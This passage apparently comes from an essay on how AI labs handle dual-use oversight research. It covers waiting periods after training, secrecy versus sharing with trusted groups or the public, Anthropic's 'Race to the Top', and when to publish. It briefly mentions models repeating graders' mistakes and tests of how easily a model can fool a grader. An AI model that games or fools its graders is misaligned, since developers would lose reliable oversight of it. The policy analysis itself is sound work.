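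Anthropic must also decide what counts as capability research during the waiting period. Suppose that three days after a new model finishes training, a safety team wants to use it to build the mathematics grader. The team calls this oversight research, but another team could use the grader to train the next model. Allowing the work would make the rule much less restrictive, while forbidding all such work would take away the safety researchers' head start. Anthropic could instead let the team build the grader but bar anyone from using it to provide rewards until the 14 days are over. Outside evaluators would need to see who used the grader and for what.

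### Closed, shared or open

Oversight research is a large share of laboratories' safety work, and some people think companies shouldn't be expected to publish it by default because it is so useful for capability. If a method makes a company's models easier to oversee and 10% cheaper to train, keeping it secret prevents competitors from getting the same savings.

If a company keeps an oversight method secret, competitors train equally powerful models without it, and nobody outside can check whether it works as well as the company thinks. The company has both safety and commercial reasons for secrecy, so outsiders can't tell which motivated it. If only cautious researchers keep their work secret, the public literature will come mostly from people who don't expect alignment to be a problem, and newcomers will learn from them.

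Some alignment researchers favour sharing dual-use work within trusted groups. One proposal involves confidentiality agreements, lists of approved people and organisations, and a forum off the public internet. Another is a network of researchers from different organisations who promise not to use what they learn to advance capability. A trusted intermediary could read the work and decide which details are safe to pass on.

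These arrangements would let several laboratories adopt a safeguard without giving it to everyone, but they are hard to enforce. Most members would work for companies that could profit from breaking the promise, and researchers can't forget an idea when they return to work. Selecting members will also tend to exclude students and people in countries with few connections to the leading laboratories. The intermediary may find that the useful part of a safeguard is also the dangerous part.

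One argument for openness is that tools improve through use. An advocate of open tools for looking inside neural networks compared them to cars and software libraries, which got better through thousands of small changes by many people. The advocate would accept capabilities arriving six months sooner, five years from now, if everyone could easily inspect their models and did so. That is a large speedup. Six months is 26 weeks, well above the 16 weeks at the top of Habryka's estimate for ChatGPT, and inspection improves safety only if developers act on what they see.

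Amodei's strategy for Anthropic also depends on publication. He calls it a "Race to the Top", in which other companies adopt published safety techniques and copy practices that attract good staff. He says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice made them choose Anthropic. Those companies, he says, then become much more interested in that practice. He admits there is a tension, because the strategy works best for the leading company, but being ahead also accelerates the field.

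Whether and when to publish depends on the kind of result. Evidence that a common training method fails should usually be public, since every developer using that method needs it and it rarely helps anyone build a stronger model. Researchers should keep some test questions private, because developers can train on published ones. A new training method with a large capability benefit is the hardest case. Its inventors could first share it with safety teams at several laboratories and a government institute, then publish on a fixed date unless someone makes a specific case against it. They can't undo publication, which favours waiting when the capability gain is large. Waiting is less attractive when other developers are about to train models that need the method as a safeguard.

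For the truthfulness study, this means publishing how often models repeated their graders' mistakes, restricting access to the questions, and delaying any method that lets companies train on worse grades. Restricting access to the mathematics grader would achieve little if several companies already have one as good. If it is much better than theirs, the team should first offer it to people checking other models' work, and keep the weights private while testing how easily a model can fool the grader.
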